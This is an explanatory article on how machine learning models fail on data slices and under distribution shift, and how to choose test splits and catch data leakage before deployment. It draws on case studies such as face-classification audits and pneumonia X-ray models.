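# How machine learning models vary across data types and unfamiliar inputs, and how to test for it before deployment

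## What an average score hides

A machine learning model is a program that learns from examples to turn an input into an output. It might turn a loan application into a probability of repayment, an X-ray into a diagnosis, or a question into an answer. Before a model goes into use, its developers normally test it on examples left out of its training and report how well it did, usually as a single average over all the test examples. A model with a high average can still fail badly on one kind of input, such as tables, photographed text, or records from a hospital that supplied no training data.

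### Terms and metrics

The modality of an input is its form, such as text, image, speech, table or time series. A slice is a subset of the data whose members have something in common, such as applicants under 25 or scans from one machine, and for which the evaluator measures performance separately. Test data are in-distribution if they come from the same source as the training data, and out-of-distribution if they don't. This distinction isn't always sharp, since a bank's applicants next year may be rather different from those in its training data.

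Accuracy is the share of cases the model gets right. ROC AUC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. Log-loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the true outcome, averaged over all cases. It penalizes confident mistakes heavily. The penalty is about 0.1 when the model gave the true outcome a probability of 0.9, and 4.6 when it gave 0.01.

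A model is calibrated when its stated probabilities or intervals match observed frequencies. If a calibrated model gives each of a thousand borrowers an 80% chance of repaying, about 800 of them repay.

### The average as a weighted sum

Suppose that a lender's model predicts whether applicants will repay. Of the test cases, 95% are salaried employees, and the model is right about 97% of them. The other 5% are self-employed, and there it is right 57% of the time, which for a yes-or-no question is close to a coin toss. Overall accuracy is the sum, over the slices, of each slice's share of the cases times the accuracy on that slice:

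0.95 × 97% + 0.05 × 57% = 92.15% + 2.85% = 95%

Now the lender advertises to freelancers, and the self-employed become 40% of applicants:

0.60 × 97% + 0.40 × 57% = 58.2% + 22.8% = 81%

The model and its accuracy on each slice are the same in both lines. Accuracy differs by 40 points between the two slices, so each percentage point of weight that moves to the weak slice lowers the average by 0.4 points.

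A slice's error rate cannot exceed the overall error rate divided by the slice's share of the cases. If the overall error rate is 5%, the model can be wrong on at most 25% of a slice that makes up 20% of the cases, but it could be wrong on every case in a slice that makes up 5%. A high average is therefore decent evidence that the model does well on large slices, but almost no evidence that it does well on small ones.

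The mix of applicants can also change which of two models looks better. A second model that scores 93% on both slices scores below the lender's model on the original test, 93% to 95%. The two tie when the self-employed make up 10% of applicants, and at 40% the second model is 12 points ahead.

Log-loss is a mean over cases, so it splits across slices the same way accuracy does. ROC AUC does not, because it also compares cases from different slices. Suppose two regions have equal numbers of borrowers, 90% of whom repay in one and 50% in the other, and a model scores applicants only by their region's repayment rate. Its ROC AUC is 0.5 within each region, no better than guessing, but about 0.74 on the pooled data. Overall calibration can also hide errors within groups. If a model predicts an 80% chance of repayment for everyone, and 90% of one half and 70% of the other repay, it is perfectly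 calibrated overall but off by 10 percentage points in each half.

### Four ways in which the data can change

A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. The lender can encounter several kinds, which require different responses.

Under covariate shift, the inputs change but the relation between input and label stays the same. The lender moves from branches to a website and gets younger applicants with lower incomes, but an applicant with a given income and debts is as likely to repay as before.

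Label shift is a change in how common each class is. For example, a downturn might double the share of borrowers who default, from 5% to 10%, while defaulters as a group look the same on paper as before, and so do repayers. A model trained before the downturn will tend to underestimate the probability of default.

In concept shift, the relation between the inputs and the outcome changes. For example, when interest rates rise, a debt-to-income ratio that used to be safe may become risky. The loan applications may look the same as they did last year, so the lender cannot detect the change from them and has to wait to see who repays.

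Subpopulation shift is a change in the mix of slices, as when the self-employed went from 5% to 40%. *Mind the GAP* (2024) defines it with a formula like the one above, in which the test distribution is a weighted sum of the groups' distributions and the new weights are unknown at training time. Real changes often combine several kinds of shift. For example, more self-employed applicants will usually also mean different incomes and a different default rate.

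*Change is Hard* (2023) further divides subpopulation shift into four basic types. Two are imbalances in the training data, of classes or of attributes. The third is a spurious correlation, where an attribute goes along with the label in the training data but not in the test data, so a model can learn it as a shortcut. The fourth is an attribute that is missing from the training data but appears in use, which is awkward for an evaluator. If the lender has never lent to farmers and its test set comes from the same files, farmers have zero weight in the average, so the score would be 95% however well or badly the model did on them.

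### The face-classification audit of 2018

The best-known documented case involves software that labels a photographed face as male or female. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) audited the commercial classifiers that Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ were selling in April and May 2017. Lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of one existing face benchmark and 86.2% of another, so the researchers built their own from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in three African and three European countries. A dermatologist provided the definitive labels for skin type.

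On this benchmark, overall accuracy was 93.7% for Microsoft, 90.0% for Face++ and 87.9% for IBM. The error rates by group were as follows.

| Group | Share of benchmark | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 21.3% | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 25.0% | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 23.3% | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 30.3% | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |

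The frequently quoted error rates of 0.8% and 34.5% are for the Face++ system, which had a respectable overall accuracy of 90%. Breaking the results down by one attribute at a time would have understated the problem. IBM's error rate was 20.3% for all women and 22.4% for all darker-skinned people, but 34.7% for darker-skinned women.

Multiplying each error rate in IBM's column by that group's share of the test faces and adding the results gives IBM's overall error of 12.1%. With the shares in IJB-A, a US government benchmark on which 59.4% of the subjects were lighter-skinned men and 4.4% were darker-skinned women, the same four error rates would average about 5%. This is not an estimate of IBM's error on IJB-A, whose photographs are also harder than official portraits, but it shows how much the choice of test faces can change an overall score.

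Buolamwini and Gebru checked whether poorer photographs could explain the gap using the South African portraits, which were of good and consistent quality and covered the widest range of skin types. The pattern held there, and Microsoft's classifier made errors only on darker-skinned women, misclassifying 23.8% of them. Buolamwini and Gebru cautioned that darker skin may go together with facial geometry or ways of presenting gender that were rare in the training data, and the audit cannot separate these possible causes.

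The figures are for products from 2017. When auditors reran the benchmark in August 2018, all three companies had released new versions. The gap between the best and worst groups had fallen from 20.8 points to 1.5 at Microsoft, and from 34.4 to 16.7 at IBM. Their overall error fell too.

Similar differences have appeared in other vendors' systems and in other tasks. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) recounts that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) later tested face recognition software and found false positive rates that differed between demographic groups by orders of magnitude. *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (2026) ran three gender classifiers on AI-generated faces, and two of them, InsightFace and DeepFace, still did worst on Black women, with accuracies between 32.5% and 58.5% depending on the image generator. The third, FairFace, stayed at 95.5%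 or above for women of every racial category. The low figures may not carry over to photographs of real people, but FairFace's result suggests that the weakness lies in particular models rather than in the difficulty of the task.

### Averages over benchmarks

Developers of language models average scores twice, first over the questions in a benchmark and then over benchmarks. The second average is also a weighted sum, and people often choose its weights without thinking about them. The plain arithmetic mean is the default in prominent test suites such as GLUE, SuperGLUE and MMLU, according to *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026), although critics have long objected that it is sensitive to outliers and combines scores whose improvements may not be comparable.

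*Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI* (Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks for language models. Its leaderboard averages scores across all the tasks, so understanding sports counts for as much as causal reasoning. Someone who wants a model for analysing accidents would probably want causal reasoning to count for more.

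Two models can have the same average score but different strengths. *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026) reports that EngGPT2-16B-A3B, an Italian model, scores almost the same on average as Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The Italian model is better at reasoning-heavy tasks and coding, but Llama is much better on long inputs, so the similar averages would mislead a buyer who wants to search long contracts.

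An average can also hide uneven performance within a single benchmark. *The Flaw of Averages* (2025) introduces Harmony, an entropy-based measure of how evenly a model's performance is spread across a benchmark's subdomains, and applies it to 19 language-model benchmarks and five model families. Benchmarks with low Harmony were more likely to overstate broad competence. Pruning subdomains that had too many questions changed scores substantially on low-Harmony benchmarks and comparatively little on high-Harmony ones. Measuring Harmony takes little effort and helps check whether an average depends on the mix of subdomains, but it can only detect unevenness across subdomains that somebody has already labeled.

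### Publishing results case by case

A reader who has only the average cannot calculate the model's accuracy on self-employed applicants. That takes the model's result on each application and a way to tell which applicants were self-employed. Burnell and colleagues therefore ask researchers to publish the result for every test case, along with its label and annotations, and to break down reported scores by features likely to matter. They cite a 2018 analysis which found that only 4% of papers at leading AI venues reported their evaluation results in full.

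One example is a breast-cancer screening system that did better overall than six radiologists. A breakdown of its errors showed that it had missed several cancers that all six had caught, and the researchers could not easily explain why. A hospital deciding whether to replace a human reader with a machine or use both needs this information.

Publishing results for each case, rather than a table of slices, also means the publisher does not have to guess in advance which slices will matter, because others can annotate the cases later. This is valuable when the data has no label for a group on which the model does poorly, a problem known as hidden stratification.

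Case-level records can reveal patterns that an average score hides. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) presents OpenEval, an archive of more than 10.7 million responses by 444 models to over 160,000 test items. One analysis covers 1,000 short deduction puzzles from the bAbI benchmark, of the type "Wolves are afraid of mice; Emily is a wolf; what is Emily afraid of?" The researchers grouped the puzzles by which models tended to succeed on them. The groups followed the puzzles' answers, although a test of deduction should have produced groups related to the reasoning. All 240 puzzles with the answer "sheep" fell into one group, and 326 of the 332 with the answer "wolf" fell into another. Part of the score apparently reflected which animal a model tended to name.

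Averages can also differ for reasons that have nothing to do with the model. Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *Every Eval Ever*, collected results for 22,235 models on 2,273 benchmarks into one format, with case-level records where these existed. They note that LLaMA 65B, an early Meta model, had two published scores on MMLU, 63.7 and 48.8, because two evaluation programs ran the test differently. When they reran three models on fourteen benchmarks and compared the results case by case with the official records, they found one task on which the Pythia models' recorded answers were empty and had scored zero. Such causes often cannot be traced, because 98% of the collected results do not identify the service or platform that ran the model.

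Case-level results also improve the statistics. In its report AI 800-3, NIST fitted a statistical model to the results of 22 language models on three benchmarks. This produced estimates of each question's difficulty and a more efficient measure of the uncertainty in the scores.

Annotating cases takes labour, and Burnell and colleagues warn that small slices produce chance findings, so someone who examines fifty slices is likely to find one that looks bad by luck. They recommend using large, varied test sets, correcting for multiple comparisons and, where possible, naming the important features beforehand. Some data, such as medical records, cannot be published for privacy reasons.

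A more serious objection is that published test questions end up in the training data of later models, making those models' scores unreliable. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* replies that developers can filter out questions they know about, and that evaluators can hold some questions back, verify who gets access or publish after an embargo. Filtering depends on developers wanting to do it. The other measures are sound, but they delay or restrict the outside scrutiny that was the reason for publishing. The complaint about extra work is weaker, since evaluators have already produced every response to compute the average and mostly just need to convert, check and upload the files.

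## Why models fail on data unlike their training data

Case-level results can show that a model is wrong about 43% of self-employed applicants, but not why. The remedy depends on the cause, and more data of the same kind helps with only some of the causes below.

### Rare cases have little influence on training

Training adjusts a model's parameters to make its average loss on the training data as small as possible. The loss ℓ measures how wrong a single prediction is, and log-loss is a common choice. For n training examples, the quantity to minimize is

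L(f) = (1/n) × [ℓ(f(x₁), y₁) + … + ℓ(f(xₙ), yₙ)]

where f(xᵢ) is the model's output for the input xᵢ, and yᵢ is the correct answer. Like overall accuracy, this is a weighted sum over the groups in the data:

L(f) = Σ (n_g / n) × L_g(f)

Here n_g is the number of examples in group g and L_g is their average loss. The usual training method, gradient descent, repeatedly moves the parameters a small step in the direction that lowers L fastest. Each group affects that direction in proportion to its share of the data.

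Suppose that the lender's training cases have the same mix as its original test cases, 95% salaried and 5% self-employed. Some change to the model would lower the average loss on salaried applicants by 0.01 and raise it on the self-employed by 0.15. The overall loss changes by

0.95 × (−0.01) + 0.05 × 0.15 = −0.002

so training favours the change, even though it hurts each self-employed applicant 15 times as much as it helps each salaried one.

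A large neural network can often avoid this trade-off because it has enough parameters to fit every training example. But it can fit a rare example without learning something that applies to similar new ones. In *Understanding out-of-distribution accuracies through quantifying difficulty of test samples*, Şimşek, Hall and Sagun (2022) trained networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. After 10 passes through the data, the networks classified 98% of the training images and 82% of the test images correctly. After 100 passes, training accuracy had reached 100%, but test accuracy was only 83%. Accuracy on CINIC-10, an out-of-distribution set with the same classes, was 57% at both points. They describe the later passes as memorization of difficult images, some of which had few similar examples in the training data.

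### Shortcuts

A shortcut stops working when the setting changes, but on familiar data it can be more accurate than the true signal. Suppose technicians at one hospital tend to place a marker on the X-rays of patients they believe to be ill. The marker agrees with the diagnosis in 95% of training cases, compared with 85% for the true sign of disease, a shadow on the lung.

A model that uses only the marker scores 95% on new X-rays from this hospital, and one that uses only the shadow scores 85%. At a second hospital, where the marker is unrelated to disease, the marker model's score falls to 50% and the shadow model's stays at 85%.

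Giving the model both features does not solve the problem. If half the patients are ill, and the marker and shadow err independently, the marker is right in about 77% of the cases where they disagree. The most accurate model for the first hospital therefore always follows the marker. A developer who chooses models by their score on that hospital's test data will choose this model, which fails elsewhere.

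*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) cites a skin-lesion classifier that relied heavily on surgical ink marks, which doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The ink was informative, since the doctors may have known things that the photograph did not show. But it would be missing when the classifier is used to help judge whether a lesion is cancerous.

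### Why gradient descent uses a shortcut it doesn't need

In the hospital example, the marker adds information because the shadow is an imperfect sign. But models also use shortcuts when the true feature is sufficient. An animal's shape is enough to tell a cow from a camel. Even so, a classifier trained on cows in grass and camels on sand tends to fail when the backgrounds are swapped. *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) attributes this to two properties of the training data, geometric skew and statistical skew.

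The analysis covers linear classifiers, which multiply each feature by a weight, add the results and predict a class from the sign of the total. The true features completely determine the class y, which is +1 or −1. The background feature is +B or −B and has the same sign as y with probability p. Examples whose background matches their class are the majority, and the rest are the minority.

Geometric skew concerns the size of the weights. On data that a linear classifier can separate, gradient descent eventually approaches the max-margin classifier, which has the smallest weights that still give every example a score of at least 1 on the correct side. Nagarajan and colleagues found that on image data the weights needed for this grow with the number of examples, perhaps because larger datasets contain more hard cases. Separating all the examples by their true features therefore takes much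 larger weights than separating only the small minority. The solution with the smallest weights uses the background to classify the majority and small weights on the true features to classify the minority.

Let r be the size of the true-feature weights needed for the minority alone, divided by the size needed for all the data. When B = 1, the weight on the background, w, satisfies

1 − 2√r ≤ w ≤ 1/r − 1

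If r is 0.01, w is at least 0.8. Swapping the background then changes an example's score by at least 1.6, which is enough to misclassify an example that had a score of 1. As the correlation disappears, the minority grows and r approaches 1, so the upper bound forces w towards zero.

Statistical skew comes from how often each combination appears. At the start of training, every example has about the same loss, so the first steps push the background weight in proportion to

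pB − (1 − p)B = (2p − 1)B

This is zero when p is 50% and 0.9B when p is 95%. Later steps can correct the mistake, but they get smaller as the loss falls. Even without geometric skew in the data, the background's contribution relative to the true features shrinks only in proportion to 1/ln t, where t is training time, and it starts higher when the correlation is stronger. Halving the contribution that remains at t = 1,000 would mean training until t is about 1,000,000.

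Nagarajan and colleagues isolated the statistical effect in neural networks by making two copies of a set of images, one with an added feature that matched the class and one with a feature that opposed it. They then duplicated the matching copy until it outnumbered the other by 10 to 1. Duplicates add no new points, so the geometry stayed the same. Networks trained on the unbalanced set relied more on the added feature, both for handwritten digits and for CIFAR-10 photographs. For the same reason, duplicating minority examples until the groups are equal removes the statistical skew but leaves the geometric skew.

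The proofs cover only linear models on deliberately easy tasks. The two skews are the only causes of failure on those tasks, but the researchers expect others in deep networks. In one experiment, most of the cat and dog photographs had a blue tint and a minority had a green one, with no relation between tint and animal. When every test photograph was green, a network's accuracy still fell by at least 20 points. The researchers traced this to a less visible correlation between the label and the difference between two colour channels, which someone checking for suspicious backgrounds would probably have missed.

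### Pneumonia models that recognized the hospital

A well-known medical study of shortcuts, *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018), used 158,323 chest X-rays from three US hospital systems. The researchers trained networks on images from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital, or both, and kept Indiana University's images for external testing. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of Mount Sinai's X-rays, compared with 1.2% at NIH and 1.0% at Indiana.

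The network trained on both hospitals had a ROC AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two sources, but 0.815 at Indiana. Its AUC was also much lower when each training hospital was scored separately, at 0.805 for Mount Sinai and 0.733 for NIH. The pooled AUC was higher because ranking Mount Sinai patients above NIH patients also raised it. Ranking patients only by their hospital's pneumonia rate gave a pooled AUC of 0.861.

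A separate network could identify the hospital from the image in more than 99.9% of cases for both NIH and Mount Sinai. Heatmaps showed that this network used a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image. They don't show that the pneumonia model learned to use the token, as is often claimed. The network that identified hospitals didn't need the token either. On average, 36 of the 49 regions of an NIH image were each enough to identify the source with at least 95% certainty, so cropping out the corner would have done little to hide the hospital.

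The stronger evidence about the pneumonia models comes from an experiment in which Zech and colleagues varied each hospital's pneumonia rate in the training data. They drew training sets of 10,000 patients from each hospital and kept the overall rate at 5%. When both hospitals had a rate of 5%, the network scored 0.739 on internal data and 0.732 at Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, it scored 0.899 internally and 0.641 at Indiana. Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, so its two scores are very uncertain and their intervals overlap. The evidence that the imbalance raised the internal score is therefore much clearer than the evidence that it lowered the Indiana score.

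In the original data, the jointly trained network scored higher at Indiana than the networks trained on Mount Sinai (0.756) or NIH (0.725) alone, so these results don't show that pooling data from hospitals is harmful. However, the joint network's internal score was a poor guide to its performance at Indiana.

### The dispute over the word "spurious"

Researchers call features like the hospital marker spurious, but they don't agree on what this means. In statistics, a spurious correlation is one that arises by chance or from a common cause, without either variable affecting the other. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2026) reviewed 287 papers and found that only 12, or 4%, relied on causality. The other criteria were that the correlation fails on new data (44% of all papers), is irrelevant to the task (36%), is harmful (28%), or is one a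 human would not use (18%). Some papers used several criteria, so the percentages overlap.

A correlation can meet one of these criteria and not another. The height of the tides and the brightness of the night both follow the phase of the moon, so their correlation is spurious in the statistical sense, but it is stable enough for one to predict the other. The opposite problem occurs with collapsed lungs, which doctors often treat with a chest tube. Zech and colleagues point out that a model that learned to detect the tube might generalize well, because the treatment is common practice, and still miss emergency department patients who do not have a tube yet.

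Bell and Wang argue that what counts as spurious depends on the developer's intentions, and that no correlation holds in every possible dataset. Nagarajan and colleagues formally define a feature as spurious if the classifier with the lowest worst-case error over a set of settings does not use it, but somebody still has to choose those settings. An evaluator can do this by listing the hospitals, devices and patients the model will encounter, then testing whether the correlation holds there. The chest-tube example shows that the list should also include the stage of care at which doctors will use the model.

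### Underspecification

Shortcuts such as relying on surgical ink improve performance on the training data, so every well-trained model can be expected to use them. D'Amour and colleagues describe a different problem, underspecification, in which the same training procedure can produce many models that have nearly equal test scores but behave differently outside the test set, and the training data do not determine which one the developer gets.

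Models that fit the same data equally well can make very different predictions about what happens later. Early in an epidemic, for example, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. A transmission rate of 0.3 with 10 infectious days gives growth of 0.2 per day, and so does a rate of 0.7 with 2 days, so both fit the early case counts equally well. But in the standard epidemic model, about 30% of the population is infectious at the peak with the first pair of values and under 5% with the second.

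D'Amour and colleagues looked for the same problem in neural networks by training models repeatedly and changing only the random seed, which sets details such as the initial parameters. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the ImageNet photograph collection. They also made 30 copies of BiT, a larger model pretrained on the JFT-300M image collection, by repeating only the final stage of training. They then ran stress tests on the copies, using inputs altered or constructed to expose a weakness. The table gives mean accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets.

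| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, unaltered | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| ImageNet, pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| ImageNet, altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| ObjectNet, objects in varied settings | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The copies scored almost the same on ordinary images, but the ResNet-50 copies' scores varied about 24 times as much on pixelated ones. A copy's score on ordinary images gave little indication of its score on the altered images. Scores varied much less on ObjectNet, although two ResNet-50 copies disagreed on about half of its images on average.

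Medical models had the same weakness. Ten copies of a network for diabetic eye disease differed more from one another on images from a camera type absent from training than on the standard test set. Two copies with nearly identical calibration on the four familiar camera types had clearly different calibration on the new one. Results for a skin-condition classifier were less conclusive because chance could explain most of the variation between skin types.

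The researchers also trained 100 versions of BERT, an early language model, to work out which person a pronoun refers to. Accuracy ranged only from 96.0% to 96.5%. The correlation between a version's gender associations for occupations and the actual share of women in those jobs varied much more, from 0.26 to 0.51. This correlation was almost unrelated to accuracy, so relying on the stereotype was evidently not necessary for a good score.

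Removing an unnecessary shortcut may not lower a model's test score. One of the hospital models in the study predicted kidney injury from patient records and relied partly on the time of day at which staff ordered tests. In a preliminary experiment, a version trained without the timestamps performed just as well on the standard test. Removing the surgical ink shortcut, however, lowers the score on familiar test data. Retraining with several seeds helps show whether a shortcut is necessary, because a weakness that varies greatly between copies is not an inevitable result of the training data. Because copies can vary, a stress-test result applies only to the trained model that was tested, and developers should repeat the test after retraining.

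Disagreement between copies of a network may account for much of the accuracy lost on unfamiliar images. Şimşek and colleagues averaged the predictions of several networks and scored each image by how uncertain the average was. Most of the drop from CIFAR-10 to its out-of-distribution variants came from images with high uncertainty. These images often lacked clear features of their class and had backgrounds common to several classes, such as plain white. Images on which the networks agreed on the wrong answer, such as planes over the sea classified as ships, accounted for less of the drop.

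### Concept shift from something nobody recorded

Sometimes the input does not contain enough information, and the missing part changes. Suppose that applicants with identical files repay 95% of the time if their mortgage rate is fixed and 75% of the time if it is variable, but the lender's form doesn't ask which they have. In the training data 10% have variable rates, so the repayment rate for such a file is

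0.90 × 95% + 0.10 × 75% = 93%

In a new region where 60% have variable rates, it is

0.40 × 95% + 0.60 × 75% = 83%

The relation between the file and repayment has changed, although neither type of borrower has. A million more records from the old region would only make the estimate of 93% more precise. The lender needs to record the type of mortgage or collect outcomes from the new region.

Labels can shift in the same way when institutions apply different standards. In the pneumonia study, Zech and colleagues counted a Mount Sinai X-ray as positive if the radiologist's report mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, a looser standard than the one used for the other two datasets. The same image could be positive in one dataset and negative in another. Radiologists also differ in when they mention a possible diagnosis, and doctors diagnose pneumonia partly from symptoms that an X-ray doesn't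 show. A model would not learn another hospital's threshold from more Mount Sinai images.

### Encodings and built-in assumptions

A model receives an encoding of the data, which may leave out important information. Zech and colleagues shrank every X-ray to 224 by 224 pixels, the size expected by a network pretrained on everyday photographs. An original of 2,000 by 2,000 pixels would keep about one pixel in 80. The researchers warn that this can erase valuable findings and make a model rely more on confounding features, such as signs of which hospital took the picture. If two X-rays with different diagnoses become identical after shrinking, a model can't tell them apart, however it is trained.

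Model designs also contain assumptions about the data. The design of image networks usually assumes that neighbouring pixels are related, which is sensible for photographs but not for tables, where column order is often arbitrary. Tables, time series and photographed text each lose information differently.

### Whether larger models avoid these failures

Larger models with broader pretraining generally do better on both familiar and unfamiliar data. BiT beat ResNet-50 on every test in the table above, including by 26 points on ObjectNet. There is also some evidence that better models depend less on irrelevant context. *Corner Cases* (2025), a study of object size and position, cites earlier work in which more accurate image models relied less on backgrounds. It also cites work in which the training data affected reliance on spurious features more than the training method did.

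Larger models still learn shortcuts. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) compared versions of the language model Tülu3 with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, all fine-tuned on the same examples. Every version had learned accidental patterns from those examples, such as giving shorter answers in Malay and Indonesian. The smallest model was the most consistently affected, but there was no clear trend with size. This would be expected if the patterns come from the data, since the same correlations were present in the training examples for all three models.

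*The Devil Is in the Details* (2025) found something similar in reward models, which score other models' answers. The ones it tested judged answers about images, and they can take a shortcut by relying on only one modality, such as the text. Increasing model size from 2 to 8 billion parameters raised overall accuracy, but models of every size did poorly on the harder out-of-distribution tests. A training method designed to reduce the shortcut raised average out-of-distribution accuracy by 6.4 points for the smallest model and 10.4 for the largest, so size and targeted training seem to complement each other.

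However, targeted training can make a model worse overall. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested 15 large vision-language models on questions built around 124 misleading correlations in real images, and even the best models often relied on them. Fine-tuning on synthetic examples helped with correlations the models had not encountered before, but reduced their overall performance.

Longer reasoning can make a model more or less accurate. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025), models predicted students' grades from facts about their lives, without any worked examples. With more reasoning, Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Opus 4 and o3-mini became less accurate in one of the set-ups, while Qwen3-32B improved. Where accuracy fell, predictions depended less on hours of study and more on sleep and stress. Later models may behave differently, but an evaluator cannot assume without testing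 that a bigger model or longer reasoning has removed a shortcut.

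## Choosing test data that match the intended use

How much harm a shortcut does depends on where people use the model, so before choosing test data, an evaluator has to write down who or what will supply the inputs, over what period and in what form. The lender might write that employees and freelancers in two regions will apply through its website during 2027 and photograph their payslips with their phones, and that the model will predict whether a borrower will default within a year as soon as the applicant submits the form.

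Each part of this description rules out some convenient test data. Clean PDFs from the branches are a poor substitute for photographed payslips, and the lender needs each file as submitted, not as staff corrected it a week later. If the old records contain few freelancers, the lender can give those few more weight. Its files contain no farmers, so it has to collect some cases or state that the test does not cover them. Because the outcome takes a year to appear, even the newest loans with known outcomes are a year old.

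### Random, temporal and grouped splits

Most evaluators get a test set by dividing data they already have. A random split selects the test records at random. In a temporal split, every test record is later than all the training records. A grouped split puts all the records of each entity, such as a patient or a hospital, in either the training set or the test set, so the test set contains only entities that are new to the model.

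*Beyond IID* (2026), which introduces BeyondArena, a benchmark of 142 tabular datasets, argues that the right train-test split depends on the application as well as the data. In its example, Alice and Bob have the same transaction records. Alice wants to find past fraud for investigators to follow up, and Bob wants to stop new fraud as it happens. Alice can use a random split because the transactions she will search come from the same historical pool as her training data. Bob needs a temporal split because he will use his model on transactions made after those in his training data.

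A random split would probably make Bob's score too high. Suppose thieves began using a new trick in March. A random split would put some of the March cases in the training data, so the model would learn the trick before being tested on the other cases. In real use, it would have to detect the first cases without any earlier examples of the trick. The strictest split is not always the right one, though, because a temporal split would make Alice's score too low by leaving her model with no examples from the period it was searching.

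A random split requires the training and test records to be exchangeable, meaning that swapping records between the two sets would not change their joint distribution. This is a weaker condition than independent and identically distributed (IID), the term people usually use for data suited to a random split. Alice's records can be exchangeable even if one thief made several of the transactions.

A grouped split is right when the model will be used on new entities. Suppose a hospital has five X-rays of each patient and puts a random 20% of the images in the test set. For any test image, the chance that the patient's other four images are all in the test set too is about 0.2⁴, or 0.16%, so for more than 99.8% of test images, the model has trained on another image of the same patient. If it can recognize patients by their anatomy, and their diagnoses stay the same, it can score almost 100% by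 recalling those diagnoses, whatever its accuracy on new patients.

In many applications, the choice of test data has to account for both time and groups. If 30% of the lender's future applicants will be returning customers, a split grouped by customer would remove all of them from the test and probably make the score too low. A temporal split keeps roughly the right proportion, and the lender can report scores for new and returning customers separately. A model that will be used at a new hospital next year should be trained on earlier years at some hospitals and tested on later years at others. This leaves fewer records for testing, and with only a handful of hospitals the result may depend heavily on which one is held out, so it is better to hold out each in turn and look at the spread of scores.

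A single cutoff date can also fall at an unusual time. BeyondArena used several progressively earlier cutoffs for its temporal datasets, training on all the data before each cutoff and testing on the period just after it. It discarded any cutoff that left less than half of the original data for training.

To see how much the split matters, the team took two grouped datasets and tested six models on each, with grouped splits and then with random ones. On musk, a dataset about molecules, almost all the models had an error of zero under random splits. The other dataset, sat11_hand_algo_runtime, concerns the running times of algorithms, and it also became much easier. The order of the models changed too. The team measured this with Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings pair by pair. If C pairs of models are in the same order in both rankings and D pairs are in opposite orders, then, leaving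 ties aside,

τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

Tau is 1 for identical rankings, 0 when half of the pairs of models swap order, and −1 when one ranking is the reverse of the other. It was 0.60 on musk and 0.49 on the other dataset, so about 20% and 25% of pairs swapped. A developer who used random splits would have got an inflated score and might also have picked the wrong model. Two datasets are too few to show how large the effect usually is, and some of the reordering on musk may be noise, since models that all have almost no error are hard to rank.

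Developers also split the training data internally to choose a model's settings, and these splits should match the intended use too. *Beyond IID* tested this in a smaller comparison of three models on temporal and grouped data. Two did significantly better when the internal splits matched the task, while the third hardly changed.

### Data leakage

Data leakage occurs when training or preprocessing uses information that would not be available in real use and that inflates the test score. An unsuitable split can cause leakage, but it can also occur when the split is right. The table lists common causes and how to check for each.

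| Route | Example | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Same entity on both sides | One X-ray of a patient is in the training set and another is in the test set | Look for patient, customer or device identifiers that appear on both sides |
| Later information in training | The training data include frauds that came to light after the test period began | Confirm that every training record, and its label, existed before the first test date |
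| Inputs that reflect the outcome | A "collections agent" field has a value only for borrowers who defaulted | Find out when each field gets its value, and rebuild the record as it stood at prediction time |
| Copies | An applicant submitted the same form twice | Search for exact and near duplicates across the split |
| Preprocessing on all the data | The team picks the most predictive columns before splitting | Fit every step on training data only, then shuffle the labels and rerun everything: ROC AUC should be near 0.5 |
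| Repeated use of the test set | The team tries 200 versions and reports the best score | Keep a final test set that nobody uses until the end |

The last two routes can produce a good score even when there is nothing to learn. Suppose a table has 100 patients and 10,000 columns of random numbers. Some columns will match the diagnosis fairly well by luck. If the team picks the best 20 columns using all 100 patients, including those in the test set, the model will do much better than chance on the test patients. Similarly, if 200 models guess at random on 100 yes-or-no cases, the best will typically get about 63 right.

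Even after a grouped split, a model may overfit to an identifier column, such as the hospital's number, that can't help it predict for a new hospital. BeyondArena removed such columns when each record had its own label. Removing them helped on average but not for every model, so it is worth testing with and without them.

Inputs that reflect the outcome are the hardest to catch, because checking the dates may not be enough. Michigan Engineering's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that researchers suspect some of the data used by a hospital model encode the doctors' own belief that a patient has sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. An order for antibiotics, for example, strongly suggests that the doctor already believes this. The order may already be in the record when the model makes its prediction, so using it is not strictly leakage, but an alert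 that follows from the doctor's order is of little use to the doctor. An evaluator can test for this by counting only predictions made before the doctor acted.

### Test data that a foundation model may already have seen

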